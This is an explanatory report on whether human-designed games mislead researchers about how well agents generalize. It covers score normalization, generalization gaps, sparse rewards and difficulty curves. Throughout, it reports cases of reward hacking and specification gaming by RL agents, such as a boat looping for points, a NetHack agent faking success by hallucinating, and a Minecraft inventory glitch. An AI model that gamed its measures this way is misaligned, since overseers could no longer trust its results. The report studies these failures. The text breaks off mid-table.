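# Does training agents in human-designed games give a misleading picture of how they generalize?

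## What a game score is taken to show

Artificial intelligence researchers often train and test agents, which are systems that observe an environment and choose actions, in games that people made for other people to play. These games range from Pong, in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth, to StarCraft II, in which players build armies and fight in real time. A high score is easy to read as a sign of general skill, and whether it is one depends on what the agent does when the game changes or when there is no game at all. Some of the features that make a game pleasant for people may also make an agent look more capable than it is.

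### Agents, rewards and policies

At each step, the environment (here, the game) shows the agent an observation, such as the pixels on the screen. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve the policy by trial and error, making actions that led to more reward more likely next time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training tries to maximize the expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, over an episode (one play of the game, from the start to game over), so a good policy will sometimes give up reward now to get more later.

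One of the two kinds of agent in this field is a policy that reinforcement learning builds from scratch. The best-known early example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, from the AI company DeepMind. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes how it learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, using only the screen, the available actions and the score. The network design and settings were the same for every game, but a separate agent was trained for each, so the policy trained on Breakout had no experience of Pong. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) puts the training at 200 million frames per game, or about 5.2 years of play across all 49 games. The learning algorithm was the general part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) separates the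 goal of an algorithm that can learn many tasks from the goal of a trained agent that can cope when its task varies. A lot of confusion about game results comes from treating these goals as the same.

The other kind of agent is a language model that acts through a harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Its game score therefore measures the model and the harness together. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, built a harness with a perception module (which can turn a puzzle board into a text list of objects and coordinates), a memory module (which stores recent moves and prompts the model to reflect on the last one) and a reasoning module that picks the action. They then ran the same models with and without it. OpenAI's o3 scored 106 in Candy Crush on its own and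 647 with the harness. Random moves averaged 116.5, so without the harness a leading model of spring 2025 looked no better than chance. In the number puzzle 2048, the harness made almost no difference to o3 (128.2 without, 128.0 with). These were small tests, with a single run each for o3, but harnesses also affect scores outside games. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model.

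### Why games

There are strong practical reasons to use games. They are cheap to run, a crash in a racing game hurts nobody, and they come with a score and human players to compare against. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed measuring intelligence by sampling from a large space of games. The following year Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, supplied the platform that much of the field adopted. They wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble situations an agent might face in practice, and made by an independent party, so that no experimenter could tailor the task to the method. Atari games met these criteria, and over 500 existed, all with the same 18 joystick actions and a screen of 160 by 210 pixels. The software usually computes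 reward as the change in score from one frame to the next, and it can run a game at up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with 60 in normal play.

Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, trace DeepMind's move from Atari to harder games with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019. They credit this work with laying foundations for AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structure. That claim is about methods and ideas that researchers carried from one project to another, and no policy trained to play Go was used to predict protein structure. They also concede that the real world has no scores or rule books.

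Games were supposed to be the fruit fly of AI, a simple case that would teach researchers about more complex ones. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue that the field instead produced agents adapted to particular games, with little ability to adapt to anything else. Bellemare and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They warned that training and testing on the same data can grossly overestimate performance, and they tuned their methods on five games before trying them on 50 others. But agents still trained for 5,000 episodes on each test game before being evaluated on it. The procedure can therefore show whether an algorithm works beyond the five games used for tuning, but not whether a trained agent can cope with anything new.

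### The human-normalized score

Raw scores do not compare across games, since a point in Pong has nothing to do with a point in Breakout. The usual remedy is the human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the average score from pressing buttons at random, and "human", in DeepMind's version, is the average score of a professional games tester. A result of 0 means the agent plays no better than chance, and 1, or 100%, means it matches the tester. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, Daley and Amato list scores of 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the human and 401.2 for DQN. DQN's result is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1, or about 1,327%.

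It is a very impressive number, and it depends heavily on who the human was. *GDI* (2021) objects that the baseline is far below the best human players, which makes claims of superhuman play misleading. The choice can matter even more than that. Bellemare and colleagues took their human scores from a beginner who had never played an Atari game and who averaged 620 points in Asterix. The tester's figure, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses as a fixed yardstick, is 8,503. The best learning agent in the 2012 experiments scored 987. On the beginner's scale that is about 210% of human performance, and on the tester's scale about 9%. (The comparison is rough, because the two sets of measurements followed different protocols.)

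An agent's score also depends on where play begins. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports DQN's results from the standard starting point and from positions partway through human games. When DQN started from the human positions, its score relative to human play fell from 43% to 7% in Alien, and from 70% to slightly below zero in Asterix, which is worse than pressing buttons at random. Its Breakout score held up fairly well, going from 1,327% to 1,149%. The table in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that new reference scores were used for these starts, so a harder starting position should have lowered the human score as well. Researchers who alter a game do not always collect new human scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) keeps the original ones for its altered games, while acknowledging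 that testing people on those games would be the correct method.

### Five steps of generalization

Whether an agent generalizes depends on how much the test differs from the training. Five levels of difference cover most cases.

| Step | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same level | Nothing except chance events | An agent that learned standard Pong plays standard Pong |
| 2. New levels, same game | The layout | A maze agent meets mazes it has never seen |
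| 3. Same game, changed rules or appearance | How the game looks or works | Pong with an opponent that stops moving |
| 4. New game | Goals, rules and controls | A chess agent plays backgammon |
| 5. Not a game | Everything, including whether there is a score | An agent with game training repairs a program |

The order is approximate, because a color change at step three can hurt performance more than a new layout at step two, depending on what the policy relies on.

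Most Atari results belong to step one. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call good performance there "repetition" and rank it as the weakest form of generalization. For the later steps the standard measure is the generalization gap. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a policy π as

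GenGap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels)

where R is the average total reward. A small gap is good news only alongside a good test score, since a policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero. And if the test levels are the training levels, the gap is zero by construction. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting it next to test performance and never in place of it.

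The choice of step can change which agent looks better. Suppose agent A has a human-normalized score of 150% on its training levels, 140% on new levels, and 30% on a version of the game with different colors and slower enemies. Agent B scores 90%, 85% and 80%. A leaderboard based only on the training levels would put A far ahead. But A's score drops by 10 points on new levels and 120 on the altered game, while B's drops by 5 and 10. Anyone who expected the game to change in these ways would be better off with B.

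Real agents can closely resemble A. In Atari Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to read the ball's height from that paddle. Blüml and colleagues altered the game so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. Returning the ball is no harder, but the cue is gone and performance drops. Images showing which parts of the screen drive the policy had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would have thought the agent was following the ball.

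### High scores and wrong goals

A game score can mislead about how an agent behaves, as well as about whether its skill carries over. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated measure in a way its designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues divide it into two overlapping kinds.

A high game score can mislead in two ways. The first is that the score itself is flawed. Bellemare and colleagues found a mild case in 2012. In Tennis and a few other Atari games, a policy that did nothing beat every learning agent, because refusing to play avoids losing points. They also needed a time limit, since an agent could refuse to serve forever. The designers of Tennis had no reason to guard against this, because they expected players to want to play. The second is that the scoring is reasonable, but the environment permits more than anyone intended, such as a glitch that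 lets the agent skip the challenge. In that case the environment needs to be fixed, rather than the reward.

Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, though it can look similar from outside. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in CoinRun, a running and jumping game where the only reward comes from touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles as capably as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent used its skills to pursue something that had coincided with the coin during training.

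Reward distinguishes the two failures. An agent that games its specification earns a lot of reward for behavior its designers didn't want. An agent with a misgeneralized goal does well in training but earns little or negative reward in the new setting. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also distinguish this second failure from a loss of skill. Their agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and lost reward, though it still avoided every obstacle. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first result shows a misgeneralized goal, because the agent could still navigate well.

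### A test for "misleading"

A drop in score after a change to the game proves little by itself, because the changed game may simply be harder. To make the question testable, this report calls a design feature misleading if removing it lowers an agent's performance, or worsens its conduct, by more than the change in task difficulty explains.

Measuring the changed game's difficulty is the hard part. One way is to train a fresh agent on it. In the invented example, agent A scored 150% on the original game and lost 120 points on the altered one. If a fresh agent reaches 140% on the altered game, then difficulty explains 10 of those lost points, and the other 110 need another explanation.

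Witty and colleagues ran this kind of control. They rebuilt Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies, so that they could edit individual parts of it. In one demonstration, the trained agent's reward fell by a factor of ten when they filled in a single line before play began, even though this left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. With a few lines filled in, or with the player starting somewhere else, the agent mostly stood still. New agents trained on those two versions reached 77% and 90% of the original agent's usual reward, so both versions were quite playable. A new agent trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, although that change would seem to make the game easier. Without the control, nobody could have known that a trained agent's poor score on that version would be weak evidence of anything.

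People can serve as a control for whether an altered game is harder. Blüml and colleagues recruited more than 120 non-experts to play 15 Atari games and then an altered version of each, usually a simplified one. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15, dipped slightly on Bank Heist and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. The most robust of the standard deep-learning agents lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the rest did worse. Because people generally scored higher on the altered games, added difficulty cannot explain the agents' losses. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, who could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game while the agents' policies stayed frozen. The team also picked alterations on which most agents were already failing, so the experiment shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

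"Games are misleading" can mean that games train agents poorly or that they test them poorly, and the two claims need different experiments. Researchers can check a game as a test by giving the same agent other tests, and check it as training by changing what agents train on while keeping the test fixed. The Amidar work did some of both. Longer training raised the agent's score in the ordinary game and slightly lowered its scores in the altered ones, so the ordinary score was a bad guide to robustness. But when the researchers began each training episode with 50 random moves, reward in the altered versions nearly doubled, so the game had become better training even though it was still a poor test.

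Dharna and colleagues note that developers refine many games over years to guide how people acquire skill. Three features that result from this work could plausibly make an agent look more capable than it is, so these are the ones to remove. The first is the visible score, which shows players how well they are doing. The second is the difficulty curve, the order and pace in which a game introduces harder challenges. The third is the limit on what a player can break. An Atari agent has 18 joystick actions, and a reset undoes whatever it does with them.

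## Scores that tell the agent how it is doing

A game's score reflects its designer's choice about what players should notice and try for. A racing game might award points for finishing, overtaking, or hitting things along the track. Some of the designer's intention can get lost when researchers turn changes in the score into reward. Atari researchers, for example, commonly clip rewards so that every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1. The agent then gets the same reward for a 10-point prize as for a 1,000-point one. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) warn in *First return, then explore* that this overemphasizes small rewards.

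A score is readable if the agent or its training algorithm can observe it, frequent if points come soon after the actions that earned them, and faithful if more score means more of what the designer wanted. A score can easily have some of these properties without the others. The result of a chess game is readable and faithful but not frequent, because it comes only at the end. A racing game that awards points for hitting targets has a readable and frequent score, but that score may have little to do with winning the race. Games made for people usually have readable and frequent scores. Their scores don't need to be faithful, because a person playing a racing game already knows that the point is to win.

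### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple and earns no points until the explorer reaches a key. *Learning to Play* (2026) uses the game as an example of sparse reward, because an agent can take many actions without changing the score. An agent that begins by pressing buttons at random therefore has nothing to learn from. If the first points required one exact sequence of ten actions, with 18 to choose from each time, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion tries. In the real game many different routes work, but they are much longer than ten actions. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) described the game as very hard for every reinforcement learning algorithm known at the time.

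The usual remedy was intrinsic motivation, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, 2019) used a different method and scored over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, shrinking each screen to a coarse thumbnail so that similar screens share one entry. It picks a promising entry, restores the saved game at that point, explores from there with random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. Once this search has found good routes, a second stage trains a policy on them in a version of the game with some randomness added.

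In the 2020 results, the trained policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human. When the researchers also gave the search information about the explorer's room, position and keys, the average rose to 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million. The game is therefore solved, but it is still hard for ordinary methods. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most intrinsic-motivation methods fail to score in it. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, now hold the best result without game-specific knowledge. They also search from saved positions, and they concede that this is often impractical with physical machines.

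A second Atari game, Pitfall, gives better evidence on whether frequent points make agents look more capable than they are. Average humans score 6,463 there, while every algorithm before Go-Explore had scored zero under the same evaluation rules. People evidently don't need frequent points, probably because they already know that pits are dangerous and treasure is worth having. Many of the algorithms comfortably beat humans in games that give points often, but they could not manage without those points. Go-Explore made up for the missing feedback by treating each new entry in its archive as progress.

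The same difficulty appears outside games. Ecoffet and colleagues simulated a robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. A leading algorithm trained for a billion frames without earning any reward, while policies trained from routes that Go-Explore found succeeded in 99% of trials.

### Early points and bad habits

Frequent points can also lead an agent away from the highest total. Anderson and colleagues built small arcade games to show this and tested 36 programs on them, mostly from a general game-playing competition. The programs were planners, which simulate possible futures with an exact copy of the game's rules before each move. They had access to the whole game and its score, but they didn't have time to search every future, so they relied on shortcuts.

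In each game, a particular shortcut fails. In SisterSaviour, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1, but only an agent that rescues all three hostages can defeat the enemies, worth 14 points each, so an agent that kills hostages for the quick points later loses. In DeceptiZelda, the best route runs past deadly enemies, so a planner that samples a few futures there finds mostly deaths and stops searching there. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints earns a point, but the tenth kills the player, so programs that form a general rule about mints fail.

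No program solved every game. Each one played each level ten times, for a total of 360 runs per level. The programs took the rational path, as the researchers defined it, in 14 runs of SisterSaviour and in 4 and 13 runs of the two DeceptiZelda levels. WaferThinMints was easier, with 235 successful runs.

When the researchers added an exit to WaferThinMints that won the game immediately, successful runs fell from 235 to 48, because most programs took the exit instead of collecting more mints. The researchers count this as falling into a trap, but a player who takes the exit has arguably understood the game, and doing so is a mistake only if the score matters more than the win.

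The planners did not learn from experience, so Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *“Superstition” in the Network*, trained agents on four of the games with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. One part of the network (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much reward to expect. The actor then adjusts according to whether the result beat the estimate. The researchers trained five agents per game and compared their average scores with those of six planners.

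| Game | What leads the agent astray | A2C | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, largest level | A nearby coin lies on a path that closes behind the agent; the other path has more coins | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| WaferThinMints | Mints pay until the tenth, which kills the agent and costs 20 points | −6.2 | 8.8 |
| Flower | Flowers are worth more if left to grow, up to 10 points | 228.9 | 605.0 |
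| Invest | Investing costs points now and returns more later | 69.6 | 190.1 |

In Flower, the agents got worse with practice. At first they were slow to reach the flowers, which gave the flowers time to grow. Then they learned an efficient circuit and picked the flowers too early, so their scores dropped. The score measured exactly what the designers wanted, but the small immediate rewards encouraged early picking.

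In Invest, the agents used only the banker who repaid soonest, who turned 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps. Another banker turned 7 into 15 after 60, twice the profit per step. The agents also ran to a far corner after each investment and waited there for the money. The walk took about as long as the repayment, and they had apparently learned, wrongly, that touching the corner produced the reward. The agents still beat five of the six planners.

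A2C and the planners are only loosely comparable, because the planners had a copy of the rules and only 40 milliseconds per move, while A2C had millions of frames of practice. The WaferThinMints agents were also still improving when training stopped. The three DeceptiCoins levels are a better test because they set the same trap at increasing sizes. A2C found the best path on the smallest level, took several times longer to find it on the next, and ended up with the worse path on the largest. It learned to pass up the early coin only when the better coins were close enough to find by chance.

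### The boat that would not finish

The highest score was still the right goal in these games, but not in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, so the benchmark score alone would have made it look like an excellent racer.

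Suppose that finishing earns 100 points once, a loop of targets earns 10 points every 5 steps, and an episode lasts 200 steps. Looping for the whole episode earns (200 / 5) × 10 = 400 points, four times as much as finishing. If the episode lasted only 50 steps, looping would earn 100 points, the same as finishing. So whether this score is faithful depends on the time limit as well as the points. Raising the reward for finishing to 500 points would make finishing worth more than looping in a 200-step episode, but looping would be worth more again in episodes longer than 250 steps.

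A more reliable fix is to pay for progress and charge for losing it. DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners to illustrate that extra rewards along the way can change the best policy unless they are potential-based. A potential φ assigns a number to every state s, and moving from s to the next state s′ earns

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Let φ be the percentage of the course that the boat has covered, and set γ to 1 for simplicity. Going from 40% to 50% earns 10 points, and drifting back to 40% costs 10. A full circle earns nothing, however often the boat repeats it.

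Making the extra rewards potential-based removes only the problem that those rewards create. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) used potential-based rewards to guide a simulated cleaning robot. Its main reward came from a sensor that counted squares with no visible dirt, and the robot could either carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it. After training, it covered two patches, delivered nothing to the bin, and scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor. Twenty of those points were for squares that had been clean from the start. Osei used a single layout and built in the loophole deliberately, so the experiment shows how this can happen but not how often it does.

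### When a proxy can be gamed

The boat's points were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when improving a proxy could make the true result worse. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

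J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. In the boat example, π finishes the race and π′ circles the lagoon.

A reward can sometimes safely leave out things the owner values. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never reverses the owner's preferences. A proxy that rewards only the attic can reverse them, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values twice as much.

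The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. It also requires a set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy stays in the set after any small enough change to its action probabilities. Two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, meets the condition. So does the set of policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy, which means that the theorem still applies when badly trained agents are excluded.

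The proof rests on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R is the reward for taking action a in state s and F counts how often the policy does so, again discounted. If two reward functions weight these counts in genuinely different ways, some small change in behavior will raise one total and lower the other.

If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always some proxy that differs from the true reward, still distinguishes between policies, and cannot be gamed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. But the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, which is no reason to think a game's designer chose one.

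The main theorem applies to almost any imperfect reward, inside a game or outside one, so it can't show that game scores are worse than other measures. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This fits CoastRunners well. High scores and good racing probably did go together among people who were trying to win, so OpenAI's assumption was reasonable, but the two no longer went together when an agent optimized the score alone.

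### How often agents game their scores

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to quantify reward hacking. They collected 15,247 episodes by running five algorithms in 15 environments: five Atari games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Asteroids), four simulated movement tasks in the physics engine MuJoCo, three grid mazes, and three environments built to provoke reward hacking. They used six automatic detectors to check for warning signs, such as proxy reward rising out of proportion to the true objective, a weakening correlation between the two, unusual sequences of actions, implausible scores, and interference with the reward signal.

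Three experts labeled 2,156 of the episodes by hand and found gaming in 21.3% of them (28.7% for Atari and 16.2% for MuJoCo). The researchers counted each remaining episode as gaming if at least three detectors flagged it. Across all episodes, the rate was 23.7% (31.2% for Atari and 18.4% for MuJoCo).

The larger set adds little support, because the detectors themselves supplied most of its labels. The researchers acknowledge this circularity and treat the rates from that set as exploratory. Even when checked against the expert labels, about one in five of the detectors' alarms was false. Two of the detectors look for odd behavior or extreme scores, which a very good new strategy could also produce.

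A more serious problem with comparing Atari and MuJoCo is that their gaming rates measure departures from different kinds of goal. Identifying gaming requires a true objective to compare the score with, and a panel of five experts had to agree on one for each environment. They used measures of game completion for Atari and energy efficiency for MuJoCo. It isn't obvious what completion means in Asteroids, which has no last level. The overall rate also includes environments designed to make agents misbehave. The study is reasonable evidence that gaming is common in games, but weak evidence that it is more common there than elsewhere.

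A separate experiment in the same study is more useful here because it independently varied how frequent rewards were and how closely they matched the true objective. Over 600 training runs in custom environments, frequent rewards reduced reward gaming by 18.7% compared with sparse ones, and rewards that matched the objective more closely reduced it by 31.2%. Ecoffet and colleagues, however, call attempts to define frequent rewards a common cause of reward hacking. Their example is a household robot that earns reward for getting closer to a coffee machine and knocks over furniture on the way. The two findings can both be right, because frequent feedback helps when it tracks the goal, but people often make feedback frequent by measuring something easier than the goal.

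### Scores that researchers added

Dharna and colleagues point out that a game that teaches people well may still give an agent too little to learn from, so researchers often add their own rewards. A flawed score in a game may therefore come from the researchers rather than the game's designers. Several cases in *AI Finds A Way* fit this explanation.

The original score in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, can reward play that doesn't bring an agent closer to winning. To win, an agent must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, which happens so rarely that agents cannot learn from it. Researchers commonly train them on the game's score instead, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters and didn't try to go deeper.

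In a set of StarCraft II battles, by contrast, the researchers wrote the faulty reward. They rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. One of the game's armies has shields that recharge, so the agents stopped short of destroying those units, let the shields recover, and damaged them again.

The programmer Peter Whidden rewarded a Pokémon Red agent for seeing new screens, to encourage it to explore. It stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept changing the image enough to count as new. The agent moved on after Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new.

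An OpenAI project in Minecraft rewarded an agent for obtaining items needed to make better tools. The agent discovered that if it clicked on a recipe and quickly closed the window, the item appeared in its inventory without being made. The agent received the reward but could not use the item to build anything. A version first trained on the opening minutes of human play did not do this, perhaps because it already knew how to make the items properly.

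These are selected anecdotes, so they don't establish how often such failures occur, but they show that a game's original score is only one cause.

### Do readable scores flatter agents?

Game scores plausibly do give a misleading picture of an agent's competence. The best evidence is Pitfall, where points are rare and people coped but the algorithms of the time did not. But this evidence comes from comparing different games, which differ in much more than how often they award points. A cleaner experiment would delay or hide the points in one game and retrain the same algorithm, with people playing both versions as a control. None of the studies above did this.

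The effect probably also depends on the kind of agent. A policy like DQN's uses reward only during training, so a readable score can't help it improve afterward. A language model agent can read the score mid-game and change its plan, so the score may help it during the test itself. Hiding the score would therefore test different things in the two kinds of agent.

Readable scores don't seem to make agents behave as intended, however, since specification gaming is common in games. A high score can mislead if nobody checks it against the agent's behavior. Dharna and colleagues describe a NetHack task in which agents had to descend several levels and find a character called the Oracle. Earlier methods often failed, and a new agent succeeded in a record 40% of attempts. When the researchers examined its play, they found that it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that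 causes hallucinations. Every monster on the screen then kept changing its appearance at random, and when one next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success.

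## Levels that get harder at a pace people can follow

Beginners can learn from a score only if they earn some points, so most games start with levels that almost anyone can finish. A platform game might open with a gap that has solid ground underneath, so a player who misses the jump loses only a few seconds. The next gap has a pit under it, and a later one has an enemy on the far side. Each level adds one new thing to what the player has already practiced, and a player who fails can try again at once. Designers tune this difficulty curve by watching people play. If many testers get stuck in the same place, the designers rework or remove that part.

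The tuning could give agents an easy start in training, and it could also remove test problems that would have exposed their weaknesses.

### How playtesting shaped ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes this process in unusual detail. The foundation set up its own studio to make 135 small puzzle games for testing AI agents. The games are turn-based and played on a grid of colored cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out both the rules and the goal. The first level of each game is a deliberately easy tutorial that shows what the controls do, and later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones. The designers discouraged games that only made a single mechanic bigger or harder. Players can restart the current level at any time.

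Ten members of the public tried each game at a test center in San Francisco. They had about 20 minutes per game, with a limit of 30. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. Games that failed went back to their developers, who looked for the level where most people had dropped out and watched recordings to see what had confused players. Altogether, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

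The foundation also wanted to rule out winning by luck. It mapped the states a player could reach in each level, estimated how often random play would win, and set a limit of one win in 10,000 tries. The limit apparently did not apply to tutorials, since random play beats the first level of one published game once in 355 tries.

As a result, every game in the collection has a known solution that a newcomer can find in under half an hour. Outside games, some problems have no solution, and others need weeks of preparation. An agent that never gives up will do well on these games because they can all be solved, but they don't test whether it can recognize a hopeless task.

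The two-out-of-ten rule is looser than it may sound. If each newcomer has a probability p of finishing a game, the chance that at least two out of ten finish it is

P(pass) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

A game that 30% of newcomers can finish passes about 85% of the time. One that only 10% can finish passes about 26% of the time, and if it fails, a revised version can be tested again. So when the foundation describes its games as fully solvable by humans, it means a few people finished each one. A typical person might well fail some of them.

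Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* that test games should be intuitive and learnable for average people, because such games probably fit the assumptions that people bring from the physical and cultural world. (François Chollet, a co-author, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation.) Requiring this of games keeps out arbitrary rules and gives researchers a human baseline. The argument is good if the aim is to measure how well an agent adapts to situations that suit people, but the results are weaker evidence of how the agent would handle problems that defy human intuition.

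A game whose difficulty rises at a pace people can follow can still be hard for agents. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, although ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions.

### Training without a curve

The effect on training is easier to measure, because researchers can remove the difficulty curve and retrain the same algorithm. Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Avalon*, a 3D survival game whose worlds are generated by an algorithm. Its 20 tasks range from eating a piece of fruit within reach to crossing chasms and fighting off predators. Each world has a difficulty between 0 and 1. The agent earns reward only by eating, so rewards are sparse, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

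The agents failed to learn when the researchers drew training worlds uniformly from the whole range. After 50 million steps, the IMPALA algorithm's score, normalized to the average human player, was 0.000 without a curriculum and 0.203 with one. Even on eating, the easiest task, it scored 0.001 without a curriculum and 0.716 with one. The agents probably failed without a curriculum because very few of the uniformly drawn worlds were easy enough for random actions to lead to food.

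The curriculum was very simple. Each task had a difficulty ceiling that started at 0, and the software drew each new world uniformly from the range between 0 and the ceiling. If the agent ate all the food in time, the ceiling rose by a small amount H. If it didn't, the ceiling fell by H. Justesen and colleagues had used a similar rule in arcade games in 2018. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the expected change in the ceiling is

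H × p − H × (1 − p) = H(2p − 1)

This is zero when p is one half, so the ceiling tends to settle where the agent succeeds in about half of the worlds it gets, unless it reaches the top of the range first. With IMPALA's setting of H = 0.005, an agent needs at least 200 more successes than failures to reach full difficulty. Avalon's difficulty curve adjusts to how quickly the agent learns, unlike a conventional game's, which is fixed based on how quickly its human testers learned.

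The curriculum did not make the agents look more capable than they were, because the test did not use it. Albrecht and colleagues tested every agent on 50 worlds per task, covering the full range of difficulty. For most tasks, a fifth of these worlds were at or near the maximum difficulty. The agents had become more capable, though they still performed far worse than people. Some of their success came from odd methods, such as opening a door by jumping while holding the latch.

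Training on basic tasks also helped agents with some harder ones. Four of Avalon's tasks require several skills in sequence. Agents that trained only on the 16 basic tasks averaged 0.027 on these four, while agents that trained only on the four averaged 0.002. Both scores are so low that the practical difference is tiny, but the result suggests that training on the test tasks themselves is a poor use of time if the agent almost never succeeds at them.

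Human players influenced even this computer-generated test. In the first round, nobody finished 26 of the 1,000 test worlds. With more players and more attempts, people finished 20 of them, and the researchers replaced the other six. Only one of the six was impossible. The other five were hard but solvable, and were replaced because no human tester had finished them, but five worlds are too few to change the results much.

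### Choosing the next level by regret

Avalon's rule works because its world generators take difficulty as a setting. In many environments nobody knows in advance which levels are hard, so a training method has to find useful ones for itself. If it simply picked the levels where the agent scores worst, it would keep choosing impossible ones. Regret avoids this problem by comparing the agent's result with what was possible. For a policy π on a given level,

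regret(π, level) = best achievable return − return of π

where return means total reward. Suppose an agent is training on three levels.

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
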